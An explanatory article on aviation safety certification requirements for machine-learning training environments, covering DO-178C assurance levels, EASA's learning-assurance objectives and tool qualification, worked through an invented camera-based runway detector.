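# Safety certification requirements for machine-learning training environments in airborne systems

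## How aircraft software is assured, and what machine learning changes

Safety certification requirements for machine-learning training environments are the conditions that aviation authorities place on the hardware and software engineers use to build neural networks for aircraft. A training environment includes the data pipelines, scripts, software frameworks and processors used to prepare data and to train and evaluate a model. It stays on the ground, but it shapes how the network behaves in flight, so a mistake in a labelling script can affect the aircraft even if the flight software contains no coding errors.

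Aviation has decades of practice in checking flight software but relatively little in checking machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has written much of the existing guidance on it. As of December 2026, that guidance is either in draft or non-binding. An industry committee is also writing a standard. Both extend an older assurance system, which starts with what happens when something on the aircraft fails.

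### Failure conditions and assurance levels

Before anyone writes software for an aircraft, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list what each function on board does, work out the consequences if it stops or (usually worse) gives wrong information, and sort those consequences into classes called failure conditions. For large aeroplanes, EASA expects a catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in ten million, and a major one less than once in a hundred thousand.

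Those targets suit parts that break at random. Software doesn't wear out, and its design errors show up whenever the conditions that trigger them arise. Testing can't show that software meets the targets either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For design errors, aviation therefore relies on development assurance, planned and documented work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and code. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, also includes in its glossary definition confidence that a system is free of unacceptable unintended behaviour, a requirement that is difficult to apply to neural networks.

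The amount of work required depends on the software's assurance level, a grade from A to E that follows from the failure condition. The last two columns show how many objectives a developer must meet under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Level | DO-178C objectives | Required coverage of the code by tests |
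| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | A | 71 | Every condition shown to affect its decision independently |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious injuries or a few deaths | B | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | D | 26 | None |
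| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | None |

Engineers assign a level, abbreviated DAL or IDAL, to a function and then to each item, meaning each piece of hardware or software that implements the function. Air traffic control equipment has parallel scales. The level describes the rigor of the development work and cannot be converted into an error rate, so level C software, for example, has no known probability of being wrong.

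### From requirement to code to test

RTCA, a US standards organisation, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard is easiest to understand through a small example, such as an altitude alert.

A high-level requirement might be that an alert switches on when the aircraft is within 1,000 feet of the selected altitude. A developer refines this into low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without further information. In this example, they might say that the software takes the absolute difference between the selected and measured altitudes and sets the alert flag if the difference is 1,000 feet or less. A programmer then implements them in perhaps two lines of code. The developer records the links between the high-level requirement, the low-level requirements and the code in both directions,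 so that anyone can trace a line of code to the requirement that justifies it, or a requirement to the code that fulfils it.

Testers also derive the tests from the requirements. A tester tries differences of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 feet, then an abnormal input, such as an invalid altimeter reading. The tester measures which parts of the code the tests run. A line that never runs means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line is unnecessary.

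Together, the links and the coverage measurements catch requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes linking behaviour to documented requirements and tests as the foundation of aviation software certification, which seems right. Linking source code to low-level requirements is an objective at levels A, B and C, so the obligation extends well below the most critical software.

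### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Some functions are hard to write as requirements of this sort. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives the example of perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve, so developers want to infer the function from data.

Take a camera-based runway detector. It is an invented system, and every number attached to it is illustrative. A camera in the nose of an aeroplane takes ten pictures a second during an approach. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each picture. Conventional software turns the corners into a deviation from the approach path and shows it to the pilots, who compare it with their other instruments. Because the pilots have that independent check, the hazard assessment rates misleading output as a major failure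 condition, and the detector gets level C. If the same output steered the aircraft with nobody checking, the level would be higher. (EASA has worked through a real relative of this system, a visual landing guidance function, with the Swiss company Daedalean.)

The detector's network has 5 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Its developers have 120,000 images from approaches to 60 airports, 2,000 per airport, and people have marked the correct runway corners in each image. Learning from examples with known answers is called supervised learning.

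Training starts with random weights. The training program runs a batch of 32 images through the network and computes a loss L, here the average squared distance between the corners that the network marked and the corners that people marked. Then it works out, for every weight w, how L would change if w changed slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

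Engineers choose the step size η (the learning rate), among other settings. One pass through 84,000 training images takes 2,625 such steps, and a hundred passes take 262,500. At the end, each of the 5 million weights has the value those small corrections left it with.

The developers divide the images into three sets:

- **Training data** (84,000 images, 42 airports), from which the program adjusts the weights.
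- **Validation data** (18,000 images, 9 airports), on which engineers compare candidate networks and settings. The weights never change in response to these images, but the engineers' choices do, so a good score on them is a little flattering.
- **Test data** (18,000 images, 9 airports), which the developers keep aside until they have made every choice and then use to estimate how the finished network performs on runways it has not met.

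Here the images are split by airport, which matters because consecutive frames from one approach are almost identical. Splitting all 120,000 images at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test set, and the test score would mostly measure memorization.

Aviation and machine learning use some of the same terms differently. In aviation, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, and verification means checking that the product meets them. EASA's wording mixes the two usages. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) quotes objectives from EASA's 2024 guidance, one of which refers to data for "training, testing, and verification" and another to data sets for "training, validation and verification".

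When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the weights to produce the trained model. They then convert it into an inference model, a version that can run on the aircraft computer. That computer only performs inference, using multiplication and addition with the fixed weights to calculate four corners from a picture.

A frozen network can be deterministic, as The Air Current points out, meaning that on suitable hardware the same picture always gives the same corners. EUROCAE's scope statement for its working group refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, but for frozen models that description fits training much better than use in flight. The randomness comes from the starting weights, the order of the images and the timing of parallel processors during training on the ground.

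### Where the trace breaks

An auditor cannot trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement, because every output depends on very many weights at once and almost every weight affects the output for every kind of picture. If the developers train again from different random starting values, they will get a network of similar accuracy with very different weights. The requirement ("mark the corners to within 3 pixels") constrains the network as a whole but barely constrains any individual weight.

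SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft industry standard, describes a similar gap. People design conventional hardware and software for human readers, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the machine develops the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to functional needs.

The program that performs inference is ordinary software, a set of loops that multiply and add, and a developer can write requirements for it, trace it and test it under DO-178C. DO-178C also already covers data files that a program reads, such as tables of numbers, but an engineer can usually explain what each entry in those files should be. For a network, a developer could write 5 million low-level requirements of the form "weight 3,204,118 shall equal 0.0173". The trace would be formally complete but useless,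 because an engineer could not usually explain why each weight should have its value.

Structural coverage has the same hidden weakness. Running the network on a single photograph, whether or not it shows a runway, executes nearly every statement in the inference loops. A developer can therefore reach nearly 100% statement coverage with one test without learning whether the network recognises runways.

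The test data can only partly fill this gap. Suppose the detector makes no serious error on any of the 18,000 test images and, generously, that the images are independent of each other. The usual statistical bound then gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/18,000, or 1 in 6,000 images. At ten images a second, that bound still allows an average of one serious error every ten minutes. Filtering across successive frames and the pilots' cross-check would help, but the test score alone provides far less confidence than aviation requires.

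EASA has adapted development assurance to components whose behaviour comes from data, and calls the result learning assurance. It involves collecting evidence about how the network was developed. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, explains that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it." When nobody can inspect a network's 5 million weights for errors, the authority examines the images, the labels, the training program and the tests on data that the developers held back.

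Assurance also relies partly on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated ranges of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. For the runway detector, these might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 km, distances between 0.5 and 3 nautical miles, and paved runways. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA treats the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred in conditions for which the developers had collected data and run tests.

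A proxy of that kind is only as good as the description. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, write that defining an ODD is extremely challenging and that the definition is often incomplete in practice. Setting ranges for single parameters is easier than describing how the parameters combine. Low sun and a wet runway may each be fine alone, but together they may produce a glare that appears in none of the 120,000 images.

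### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of the code, the item and the system. EASA extends the V into a W by adding a second descent and ascent for learning. It applies the W to what it calls the AI/ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware and software items that contains at least one model and that engineers treat as one unit. The last column of the table shows where each step takes place.

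| Step | What the runway-detector team does | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements for the constituent | States what the detector must achieve, its ODD, and its data quality requirements (what the images and labels must satisfy, including origin, accuracy and integrity) | Conventional requirements work |
| Data management | Collects, labels, cleans and splits the images, and checks them against the data quality requirements | **Training environment** |
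| Learning process management | Chooses the network design, loss function, learning algorithm and settings, and fixes the measures of success | **Training environment** |
| Model training | Runs the training, compares candidates on validation data, freezes the weights | **Training environment** |
| Learning process verification | Measures the trained model on test data, and checks its stability and robustness | **Training environment** |
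| Model implementation | Converts the trained model into the inference model | Starts in the **training environment**, ends with the tools for the aircraft computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks that the conversion kept the model's properties, and runs it on the target hardware | Aircraft computer |
| Independent data and learning verification | Has people who did not do the work confirm that the team managed the data and the learning properly | Review of records from the **training environment** |
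| Requirements verification | Tests the constituent against its requirements, and then the system | Test rigs and aircraft |

The first V runs from the requirements to the end of learning process verification, and the second from implementation back up to the system. At the central peak of the W, the team has a verified trained model that has not yet been converted to run on the aircraft computer. Verifying the model at this point lets the team determine whether a detector that misses runways on that computer already missed them before the conversion.

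Four of the nine steps take place entirely in the training environment, a fifth starts there, and a sixth depends on its records. The closest equivalent under DO-178C is the office where programmers write code. The standard covers that office in relatively little detail because reviewers can read the code afterwards and testers can trace it. With a network, much of the evidence exists only if the team kept it at the time. A deleted image or an unrecorded random seed, for example, is hard to recover from the weights.

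EASA attaches objectives to the steps. An objective is a result that the applicant (the company seeking approval) must show. Several concern the training environment directly. Among those quoted by Christensen and colleagues, LM-07-SL has the applicant "provide evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process", and LM-11 calls for an analysis of the stability of the learning algorithms. DM-07 covers verification of the data throughout data management. LM-03 covers the credit that an applicant takes from the training environment and the tool qualification that follows from it. Taking credit means relying on the environment's output in place of work that someone would otherwise do or check.

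### The documents and their force

EU aviation regulations are binding. Beneath them, EASA issues specifications and acceptable means of compliance, which an applicant normally follows but may replace with another method if EASA accepts it. *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02, which sets out the W-shaped process in its current form, is neither a regulation nor one of these specifications or means of compliance. EASA published it on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, an EASA representative. Levels 1 (assistance to the human) and 2 (teaming between human and AI) describe how much the human hands over and are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. The runway detector, which only informs the pilots, would be Level 1.

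Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes its contents in the foreword as a first set of usable objectives that do not amount to "definitive or detailed guidance", and warns in a disclaimer that following them does not guarantee approval. Applicants would still be unwise to ignore the paper, because EASA reserves the option of referring to it in a particular certification project through a Certification Review Item, the document in which the authority and the applicant record how they will handle an issue that the existing rules do not cover.

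Such material can gain force without a general rule, as a British example shows. The existing specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover machine-learning systems, so the UK CAA, the British aviation authority, drew on EASA's framework for a special condition, which is an extra requirement that an authority writes for a novel design feature. A special condition is part of the certification basis for the project to which it applies.

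EASA is developing the general rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* bases the work on Issue 02 and divides it into four parts: a general framework for trustworthy AI, its means of compliance and guidance, changes to the rules for the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act identifies, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes. The regulation on initial airworthiness, under which the runway detector would need approval, is listed for amendment.

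The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and affects aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2), which include data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A developer of airborne equipment would therefore encounter these requirements through aviation rules. Issue 02 discusses the Act only as a Commission proposal, so the rulemaking has had to combine a technical framework with a law that was not yet final when the framework was written.

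EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to its title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, means of compliance and guidance on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology and says they include data governance. Requirements this general probably leave details such as random seeds and framework versions to the means of compliance, and those details account for most of the work of assuring a training environment.

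The comment period for the NPA closed in March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments, and that a second proposal, for the individual aviation domains, was yet to come. The NPA is still a proposal, so nobody can certify a runway detector against it.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned in its AI roadmap. The new issue adds Level 3 (advanced automation), symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that, under the new issue, an applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could also claim a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

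For the training environment, the best guide to how the proposed text relates to Issue 02 is Christensen and colleagues' table matching the old objective numbers to the new. The objective on reproducible training (LM-07-SL) splits into S-LM-04 and SU-LM-05, and the objective on the stability of learning algorithms (LM-11) also becomes SU-LM-05. It looks as if EASA has combined reproducibility with learning stability and moved the rest of LM-07-SL, on choosing a suitable family of models, to a separate objective. Data verification (DM-07) becomes SU-DM-06. The prefixes seem to show which techniques an objective covers, with S for supervised and U for unsupervised learning. Christensen and colleagues quote only the Issue 02 wording, so their table indicates that the proposed text still covers these subjects, but not whether EASA has made the requirements stricter.

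The industry standard has taken longer. EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Developers expect it to become a means of compliance, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for neural networks, bases its certification plans on that expectation. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. A public consultation in Europe followed from August to mid-September, and at that point the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026.

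It missed that date. EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the committee's page showed the status "Draft" on 2 October 2026, with a target of 31 December 2026. Given the record so far, that target may slip too. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists companion reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

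The first issue of the standard is deliberately narrow. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning with models that do not adapt after deployment, and only up to level C. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. The runway detector barely qualifies. A change in the cockpit procedure that removed the pilots' cross-check could raise it to level B, outside the standard's scope, even if the model's weights stayed the same. The draft also leaves out information security. This gap matters for training environments because anyone who can write to the image store can alter the detector. EUROCAE has put that subject into a separate report, which is also in draft.

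The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out its approach mainly in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) dates to July 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is frozen before it flies, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA prefers to start with learned AI, proceed in small steps and rely on industry consensus standards. ED-324 would be the obvious candidate, and the committee presented its draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. The roadmap contains nothing like EASA's numbered objectives for a training environment. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. An American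 developer of a runway detector who wants detailed written expectations for the training environment would currently have to use European ones.

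## Errors in the training environment and when its tools must be qualified

The runway detector's developers wrote only a small part of its training environment. Most of it is general-purpose software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a project that EASA and Daedalean ran together in 2020 and 2021, describes the usual stack in four layers. The top layer is a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which engineers use to define the network and to calculate how the loss changes with each weight. The framework calls numerical libraries, which contain fast routines for individual operations. A third layer, such as Nvidia's CUDA, launches those routines on the processors, and drivers at the bottom schedule the jobs and move the data. The processors are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which a team may own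 or rent from a cloud provider.

The team adds its own code to this stack. People mark the runway corners with a labelling tool. A data loader reads the images and labels from storage, resizes them and supplies them in batches. A training script sets the loss, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An evaluation script runs the trained network on held-back images, compares its corners with the ones people marked, and prints a score.

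No team can inspect all the code that a training environment depends on. In April 2021 TensorFlow alone contained more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files. GPU makers keep much of their driver code secret, and a team that rents machines can't easily confirm that the machines executed the intended instructions. The team may not even control which routine runs. One of Nvidia's libraries can search for the fastest version of an operation for a given input, so a change in image size may change which code does the arithmetic. However, Cima and colleagues point out that the training environment doesn't have to run in real time or be highly reliable, "as long as errors are detected", but some errors are much easier to detect than others.

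### How errors reach the aircraft

The errors in this table are invented, like the detector, but they are of ordinary kinds.

| Part | Example error | Effect in flight | Does the test on held-back images reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling tool | Stores every corner 4 pixels too low | Detector marks every runway 4 pixels low | No, because the test labels have the same shift |
| Data loader | Silently skips files it cannot decode, all from a camera used on winter flights | Detector has hardly met a low winter sun | Not if the same loader reads the test images |
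| Training script | Uses the wrong learning rate in the later passes | Detector is less accurate than it could be | Yes, as a lower score |
| Framework | Calculates the gradient of one layer wrongly | Detector is less accurate, perhaps only in some conditions | If the test set has enough pictures of those conditions |
| Numerical library | One version of a routine rounds badly | Slightly different weights | Only if the effect is large |
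| Processor | A memory fault alters some weights in the last pass | Anything from nothing to nonsense | Nonsense, yes |
| Evaluation script | Leaves out pictures in which the network finds no runway | Detector misses runways | No, because the script hides them |

An error in the training framework changes the network's weights. The team tests the network after training, so the damage is present during testing even if they never learn of the error. Widespread damage lowers the test score and prompts an investigation, but damage limited to a narrow condition, such as wet runways under a low sun, lowers the score only in proportion to those images' share of the test set, which may be zero.

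An error in the evaluation script can make the test results misleading without changing the network's weights. Suppose the network finds no runway in 540 of the 18,000 test images (3%) and the script averages the corner error over the other 17,460. The team then has a good average and no record of the missed runways. In flight, at ten images a second, the detector would miss the runway about once every three seconds. The team probably also used the script to compare candidate networks on validation data. If so, a network that gave no answer on hard images would have scored better than one that tried, and the team would have picked it.

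The labelling tool and the data loader can introduce an error into the network and also hide it during testing, because they handle both the training data and the test data. If one pixel covers 0.03 degrees of the camera's view and labels are stored four pixels too low, the network learns to mark runway corners four pixels too low. It can still get a perfect score, because the test labels are shifted by the same amount. The runway then appears 0.12 degrees further below the horizon than it is. At 3 nautical miles, this makes the display show the aircraft about 12 metres too high, which is the more dangerous direction for an error on approach.

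The team can catch a shift like this only with test labels produced another way, for example corners calculated from surveyed runway coordinates and the aircraft's recorded position. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA says applicants should look for annotation errors and errors from data-cleaning tools, among other things, and advises special attention to checking the labels.

EASA warns that correcting the data or the learning settings after the test evaluation may invalidate the test set. For example, if a poor score on the nine test airports leads the team to find a framework bug, and they fix it and retrain, those airports have influenced the development. Strictly, the team may then need images from nine new airports.

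### Objectives LM-02 and LM-03

EASA deals with the training environment in two short objectives, both on page 68 of Issue 02. Under LM-02, the applicant captures the requirements for managing the learning and training processes. EASA lists eleven kinds of requirement. One is "training environment (hardware and software) identification", and others include the choice of learning algorithm, the loss function and its link to the performance measures, the acceptable levels of robustness and stability, and how the weights are initialized.

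EASA doesn't define how detailed the identification of the training environment should be. For the detector, the team couldn't rebuild the environment from "PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs". A useful list would give the version of every layer in the stack, the GPU model and the exact revision of each of the team's scripts. The suggested means of compliance for LM-02 mostly covers other steps, in which the applicant describes in the planning documents how it selected and validated the requirements, sets acceptable levels for the various measures, and confirms that the system can't keep learning in service.

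Under LM-03, which is a single sentence, applicants should record what credit they want to take from the training environment and then "qualify the environment accordingly". EASA offers an anticipated means of compliance for every learning-management objective (LM-01 to LM-15) except LM-03 and LM-15. The omission does little harm for LM-15, which only requires the applicant to describe the resulting model in writing. For LM-03, it leaves out most of what a developer would want to know, such as which parts count as the environment, what "accordingly" means in practice, and who judges it.

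Developers may take credit from a tool for one claim and not for another. If the detector's developers argue that the network is good because the training program minimised the loss correctly, they take credit from the framework, the libraries and the processors. If they argue instead that it is good because it marked the corners correctly on 18,000 images from unfamiliar airports, they take credit from the evaluation script, the data loader and the test labels, but not from the optimiser. A sensible response to LM-03 would therefore start by listing the claims and the tools that have to work for each claim to hold.

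Under LM-05, the applicant records the loss and error curves during training. Cima and colleagues suggest that smoothly falling curves could support a qualitative safety argument as a sanity check. An applicant who uses them this way takes credit for them, and can easily overlook that the code that writes the curves has become part of the evidence.

### When a tool needs qualification

The meaning of "qualify" can be taken from existing practice for conventional software. Section 12.2 of ED-12C (the European edition of DO-178C) gives the test for whether a tool needs qualification, and a companion standard, ED-215 (published in the US as DO-330), gives the method. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a development tool such as a compiler or code generator can introduce errors into the airborne software,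 and that it needs qualification when a team relies on its output without full manual verification.

Under ED-12C, a tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and its output is not checked as the standard's verification section specifies. A program that records which lines of code the tests executed meets both conditions if nobody checks its results by hand. A compiler normally does not meet the second, because testers check its output by running the compiled program. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) presents this as a choice between verifying a tool's output and using a qualified tool.

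If a tool needs qualification, its tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the assurance level of the airborne software and on which of three criteria the tool meets. TQL-1 is the strictest.

| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Produces output that becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
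| 2 | Automates verification and could miss an error, and developers also use its result to cut some other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could miss an error within its intended use | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks source code against coding rules in place of a human reviewer falls under criterion 3. If the team also uses a clean report from the program to justify skipping some tests, the program falls under criterion 2, because the team now relies on it for more than the review.

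Qualifying a tool takes far more work at TQL-1 than at TQL-5. At TQL-5, the user records what the tool has to do in the project, which version is used and on which computer, tests that it does so, and keeps it under configuration control. The user doesn't need the tool's source code or any record of how it was developed. At TQL-1, the developers have to show roughly what they would for level A flight software, including requirements, a design, source code traced to both, independent reviews, and tests that exercise every condition in every decision. From TQL-4 up to TQL-1, qualification requires evidence from the tool's development, which a customer who downloaded the tool usually can't supply.

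*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* notes that qualification is tied to a specific application and that the user bears full responsibility for it, so a developer cannot buy a tool that is qualified for all purposes. A supplier can help with a qualification kit, which may include the tool's requirements, user instructions, known error messages and test reports. With a kit for a machine-learning framework, the detector's developers would still have to show that the kit covered the operations their network uses, on their processors.

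### The runway detector's tools

The framework produces the weights that, once converted, are used in flight. Cima and colleagues accept that the whole learning environment could be treated as a criterion 1 tool, but add that the resulting requirements might be impossible to meet. Because the detector is level C, the environment would have to be qualified to TQL-3. The team would then need requirements, design and statement coverage for every part of the framework it uses and for the underlying numerical libraries, some of which come without source code. The only realistic option is to take no certification credit from the framework, which requires verifying the weights in some other way.

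The evaluation script falls under criterion 3 if it just automates a comparison that someone could make by hand. If the team also uses its score to justify skipping other work, such as qualifying the framework, the script arguably falls under criterion 2. At level C, both criteria require TQL-5. Qualifying a few hundred lines of the team's own code is modest work, and one way to do it is to run the script on made-up inputs whose correct score the team already knows. The team could also avoid qualification by having a second person independently write another version of the script and comparing the two sets of results for every image.

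The table therefore sets the strictest qualification requirements for the framework, whose errors testing can often detect, and light ones for the script that could hide those errors. That ordering suits conventional software, where a verification tool is one safeguard among several, but a network has fewer safeguards. Still, the arrangement is convenient because the script that matters most also takes the least work to qualify.

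The tool qualification criteria don't fit labelling tools well. Corner labels are not part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 doesn't apply on a plain reading, although a wrong label changes the weights, which are part of that software. The labels on the test images act as the expected results, and a wrong one can conceal a failure, which suggests criterion 3 and TQL-5. None of the criteria clearly applies to tools that label the training images, or to the data loader.

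A person can check the labels by eye. At ten seconds per corner, a reviewer would need 200 hours, or about five working weeks, for the 72,000 corners in the test set, and some 1,330 hours for all 480,000 corners in the data. Either is possible for an aviation project, and a complete review removes the need to qualify the tool. The reviewer would have to display the images in different software, because a tool that stores corners four pixels too low may well draw them four pixels too high when it reads them back, which would hide the error.

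### How the demands change with the assurance level

If the airline dropped the pilots' cross-check and the runway detector moved to level B, a framework under criterion 1 would go from TQL-3 to TQL-2, and an evaluation script under criterion 2 from TQL-5 to TQL-4. The second change would be the greater burden in practice, because the team was never going to qualify the framework but would now need development records for its own script, which may have taken only an afternoon to write.

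EASA's Issue 02 has its own chapter on proportionality, which scales the objectives by risk so that applicants with less critical functions face lighter requirements. Within the learning objectives, the clearest limit by level is on unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA initially restricts it to constituents with level D items, partly because the objectives on generalisation bounds (LM-04 and LM-14) are harder to meet without labels. For any safety-related application, the test set should share no data points with the training or validation sets, and EASA expects stricter independence for more critical applications.

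The draft industry standard works similarly, up to its limit of level C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the safety effect at system level determines which development objectives apply and which records the developer must produce.

Researchers have found that machine learning fits existing rules most easily at level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the DO-178C objectives and concludes that a developer can satisfy the level D subset with a machine-learning workflow, despite major incompatibilities between the two. This is possible because DO-178C has no objectives at level D for tracing source code to low-level requirements or for structural coverage, so developers don't have to explain individual weights. Both objectives apply at level C, where learning assurance has to compensate for the difficulty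 of meeting them.

### The comparison with compilers

Developers who would rather not qualify their machine-learning frameworks have a good precedent in compilers. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that the aircraft computer executes, so a compiler bug can put a fault into flight software. Yet developers rarely qualify compilers, even for level A. Instead, they test the compiled program against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At level A they also look for machine instructions that don't correspond to anything in the source. By the same argument, a training framework would not need qualification if developers verified the trained model thoroughly.

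Cima and colleagues give the argument a mathematical footing. What an applicant wants to know is the generalisation gap, the difference between the network's error on the data it learned from and its error on pictures it will meet in service. One classical result bounds the gap, with probability of at least 1 − δ, by

gap ≤ √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training images and d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of possible networks is. The formula has no term for the optimiser, the number of passes, the framework or the GPU. A framework with a faulty gradient would settle on a worse network from the same family. Its measured error would be higher, and the bound on the gap would be the same. In theory, they write, the training process is irrelevant, provided that the final network does belong to the family.

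For networks of the common type they discuss, d grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. With 5 million weights and, for example, 50 layers, d is close to 4 billion. The bound is useful only when the training images far outnumber d, and the detector has 84,000. EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that for large models the bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". In the meantime, it says, applicants can use testing to get bounds that don't depend on the model's complexity, but this requires a large test set.

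So the theory shows that the developers don't need to trust the training program, but they still depend on testing. Every form of the argument needs a measured error, which comes from the evaluation script.

Cima and colleagues base a strategy on this. If compressing the model requires further training, the developers do the compression during the original training. They then evaluate the trained model, assess how the later conversion affects it, and check on the aircraft computer any property they couldn't establish with enough confidence on the ground. This avoids much of the concern about GPUs and drivers, because the evidence comes from the trained model and the aircraft computer. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft computer isn't built to process large amounts of data, so running whole data sets through it may be difficult.

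The same report also describes where the comparison with compilers fails. A compiler's source code determines what the output should do, so if a test fails, an engineer can compare the machine instructions with the source and find the discrepancy. In training, Cima and colleagues write in their conclusion, the whole process influences the output, from the data and the framework to the specialised hardware. No comparable document specifies what value an individual weight should have.

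The wording of ED-12C is a problem for the compiler camp too. A tool doesn't need qualification if someone verifies its output as the standard's verification section specifies. At level C, that involves reviewing source code and low-level requirements and measuring coverage, which don't mean much for weights. Read literally, ED-12C therefore makes the exemption unavailable, and the framework needs a qualification it can't obtain. Anyone who wants the exemption has to argue that learning assurance is an adequate substitute for the missing reviews. That seems to be the purpose of learning assurance, but LM-03 doesn't settle whether it is adequate.

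### What a clean test result is worth

Those who doubt the substitute point out that testing is finite. The arithmetic is simple. If a network fails on a fraction p of pictures, the chance that it gets through n independent test pictures without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The bound of 1 in 6,000 for the detector comes from applying this rule to its 18,000 test images.

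That figure was generous, because the images are not independent. They come from nine airports, and 2,000 pictures of the same runway have a great deal in common. If the detector's mistakes depend mostly on the runway (an unusual surface, say, or a road running parallel to it), the relevant number of trials is nearer nine. A clean result at nine airports is consistent with failure at up to 28% of all airports. (The shortcut 3/n gives 33%, but it is rough when n is small.)

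Suppose that a framework error makes the network fail on one image in 100,000. Even if the 18,000 test images are all independent, the chance that they include such an image is only about 16%, so the test would probably miss the error. An approach from 3 to 0.5 nautical miles at 140 knots lasts a little over a minute and produces about 640 images. The detector would fail on an image in about one approach in 155. A filter over successive frames would probably remove an isolated failure, but a fault that depends on the scene is likely to last for many frames.

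More testing is not a practical way to close the gap. To support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, the figure associated with major failure conditions, the team would need 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or about 11 billion images at ten per second.

Defenders of the compiler comparison can fairly point out that conventional level C software is not tested for 300,000 hours either. But people also read that software's code and trace it to requirements. Assurance of a network depends much more on tests, and the rule of three describes how much those tests can show.

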